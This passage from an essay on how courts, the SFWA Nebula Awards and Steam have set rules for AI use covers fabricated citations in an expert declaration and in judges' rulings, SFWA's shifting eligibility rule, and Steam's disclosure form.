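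Hancock's final declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He stood by every opinion in it, and AI may well not have changed any of them. But readers need an expert's sources to test the opinions, so changing the sources can do substantive damage even when the conclusions stay the same. An effect-based rule covers this damage only if it counts references as part of the substance.

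In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* and refused to consider a corrected version. She accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not criticise Hancock for using AI in research. She objected to his signing false citations under penalty of perjury. She was particularly troubled that he normally checked references with software for academic articles but had not done so for the court.

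Provinzino suggested that lawyers may now have to ask witnesses whether they used AI to draft their declarations and how they verified the results. Asking about AI use would probably have helped here, because Hancock knew that he had used GPT-4o. It would help less with ambient assistance, which witnesses may not notice, but lawyers could still ask every witness how they checked their references.

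### Two judges who withdrew rulings

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. The news site MeriTalk listed the errors. An order by Henry Wingate in Mississippi named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case. A decision by Julien Neals in New Jersey contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and misstated their outcomes. Both judges explained themselves in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether their staff had used AI.

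Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the court file. The phrase makes the tool's role sound preparatory, but a ruling is based partly on who the parties are and what the witnesses declared, and some of the errors were about these facts. Wingate had called the mistakes "clerical" in August, and he now explained that he had meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in the legal reasoning or the result.

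In the other case, Neals reported that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. His chambers already prohibited generative AI in research and drafting, but he had told staff this only orally. The intern's use therefore broke the rule, and the dispute was about why the rule had not prevented it.

Both judges said the rulings had not gone through their usual reviews, according to The Star's *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). They then changed their procedures in different ways.

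| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about AI | Put the existing ban in writing | No new ban mentioned in his letter |
| Rule about checking | Several levels of review for opinions | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases |

A written ban is clearer than an oral one, but clarity may not have helped much, since Neals wrote that the intern had also broken the law school's own policy. The printed cases are a more direct safeguard, because a clerk cannot print a case that does not exist, whether a person or an AI tool invented it. They would not have caught the wrong parties, which the second clerk would need to catch.

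Wingate also mentioned in a footnote that his chambers' citation-checking software includes AI, and that clerks verify its work. A judge who bans AI from legal research has to decide whether the ban covers such software. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that some judges and law professors thought Neals had gone too far. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 was more permissive. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley releases judges' responses owning up to AI use*, it allowed staff to use and experiment with AI and recommended that they consider whether to disclose that use.

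### Awards for writing by people

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) gives the Nebula Awards, which its members vote on. According to its own statements, SFWA announced a rule about language models on 19 December 2025 and replaced it within hours.

| Date | What SFWA announced |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Works "wholly written" with LLMs are ineligible, and authors must disclose any other use to voters |
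| Later that day | Works written "wholly or partially" by LLMs are ineligible, and any use during the writing process disqualifies a work |
| 22 December 2025 | An apology and a survey about LLMs in creative writing |
| By February 2026 | Guidance with examples of acceptable and disqualifying uses |

SFWA's *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025) set out the original rule, which left most of the judgement to voters. An author could disclose that a chatbot had suggested a title, and each voter could decide whether that mattered. Jane Friedman's *Nebula Awards prohibit LLM use at any point during the writing process* described many writers' outrage that AI-assisted work could qualify at all. Ristau's *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* (2025) then set out the stricter rule. In its apology, the board said it had been trying to inform voters about the many forms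 of LLM that now influence writing, but had made things worse.

Under the stricter rule, authors still have to disclose any use of an LLM, but disclosing it now disqualifies them. An author who used one only a little therefore has a strong reason to stay quiet or to decide that the use doesn't count.

Read literally, the rule could disqualify a novelist whose spell-checker runs on a language model. To prevent this, SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) lists spellcheck, "rules-based editing tools" and database searches as generally acceptable. Having an LLM draft any language, change a passage's tone or rewrite it for consistency is disqualifying. The list identifies spellcheck by its task but other acceptable editing tools by their technology. A spell-checker that runs on a language model is therefore acceptable under the guidance but still seems to break the rule that the guidance explains. The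 examples also don't settle whether a writer may ask a chatbot for plot ideas and then write every word alone.

SFWA accepts that nobody can perfectly determine whether an author used an LLM, so it relies on authors' good faith. Its technology committee also planned a library of common writing tools that would explain how much each one uses LLMs and how to turn off its LLM features. The library would help with ambient assistance more directly than another change to the rule, though someone would have to update it whenever the software changed.

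Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam, dealt with the same difficulty by basing its rule on where the AI's output ends up. In its revised form of January 2026, Valve acknowledged that many game development programs "have AI-powered tools built into them", according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. Developers no longer have to declare tools that only make their work more efficient. They must declare AI-generated material in their marketing, or in content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. A studio can apply this rule without knowing about every AI feature in its software, but it still needs to know where its art, music and dialogue came from.

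Code is harder to place, because players never read it but it determines how the game behaves. The revised form exempts AI code helpers, but a March 2026 copy of Valve's *Content Survey*, the form's public documentation, still listed code among the AI-assisted content that developers must describe. A studio using a code helper would therefore have had to declare it under the documentation but not under the form.
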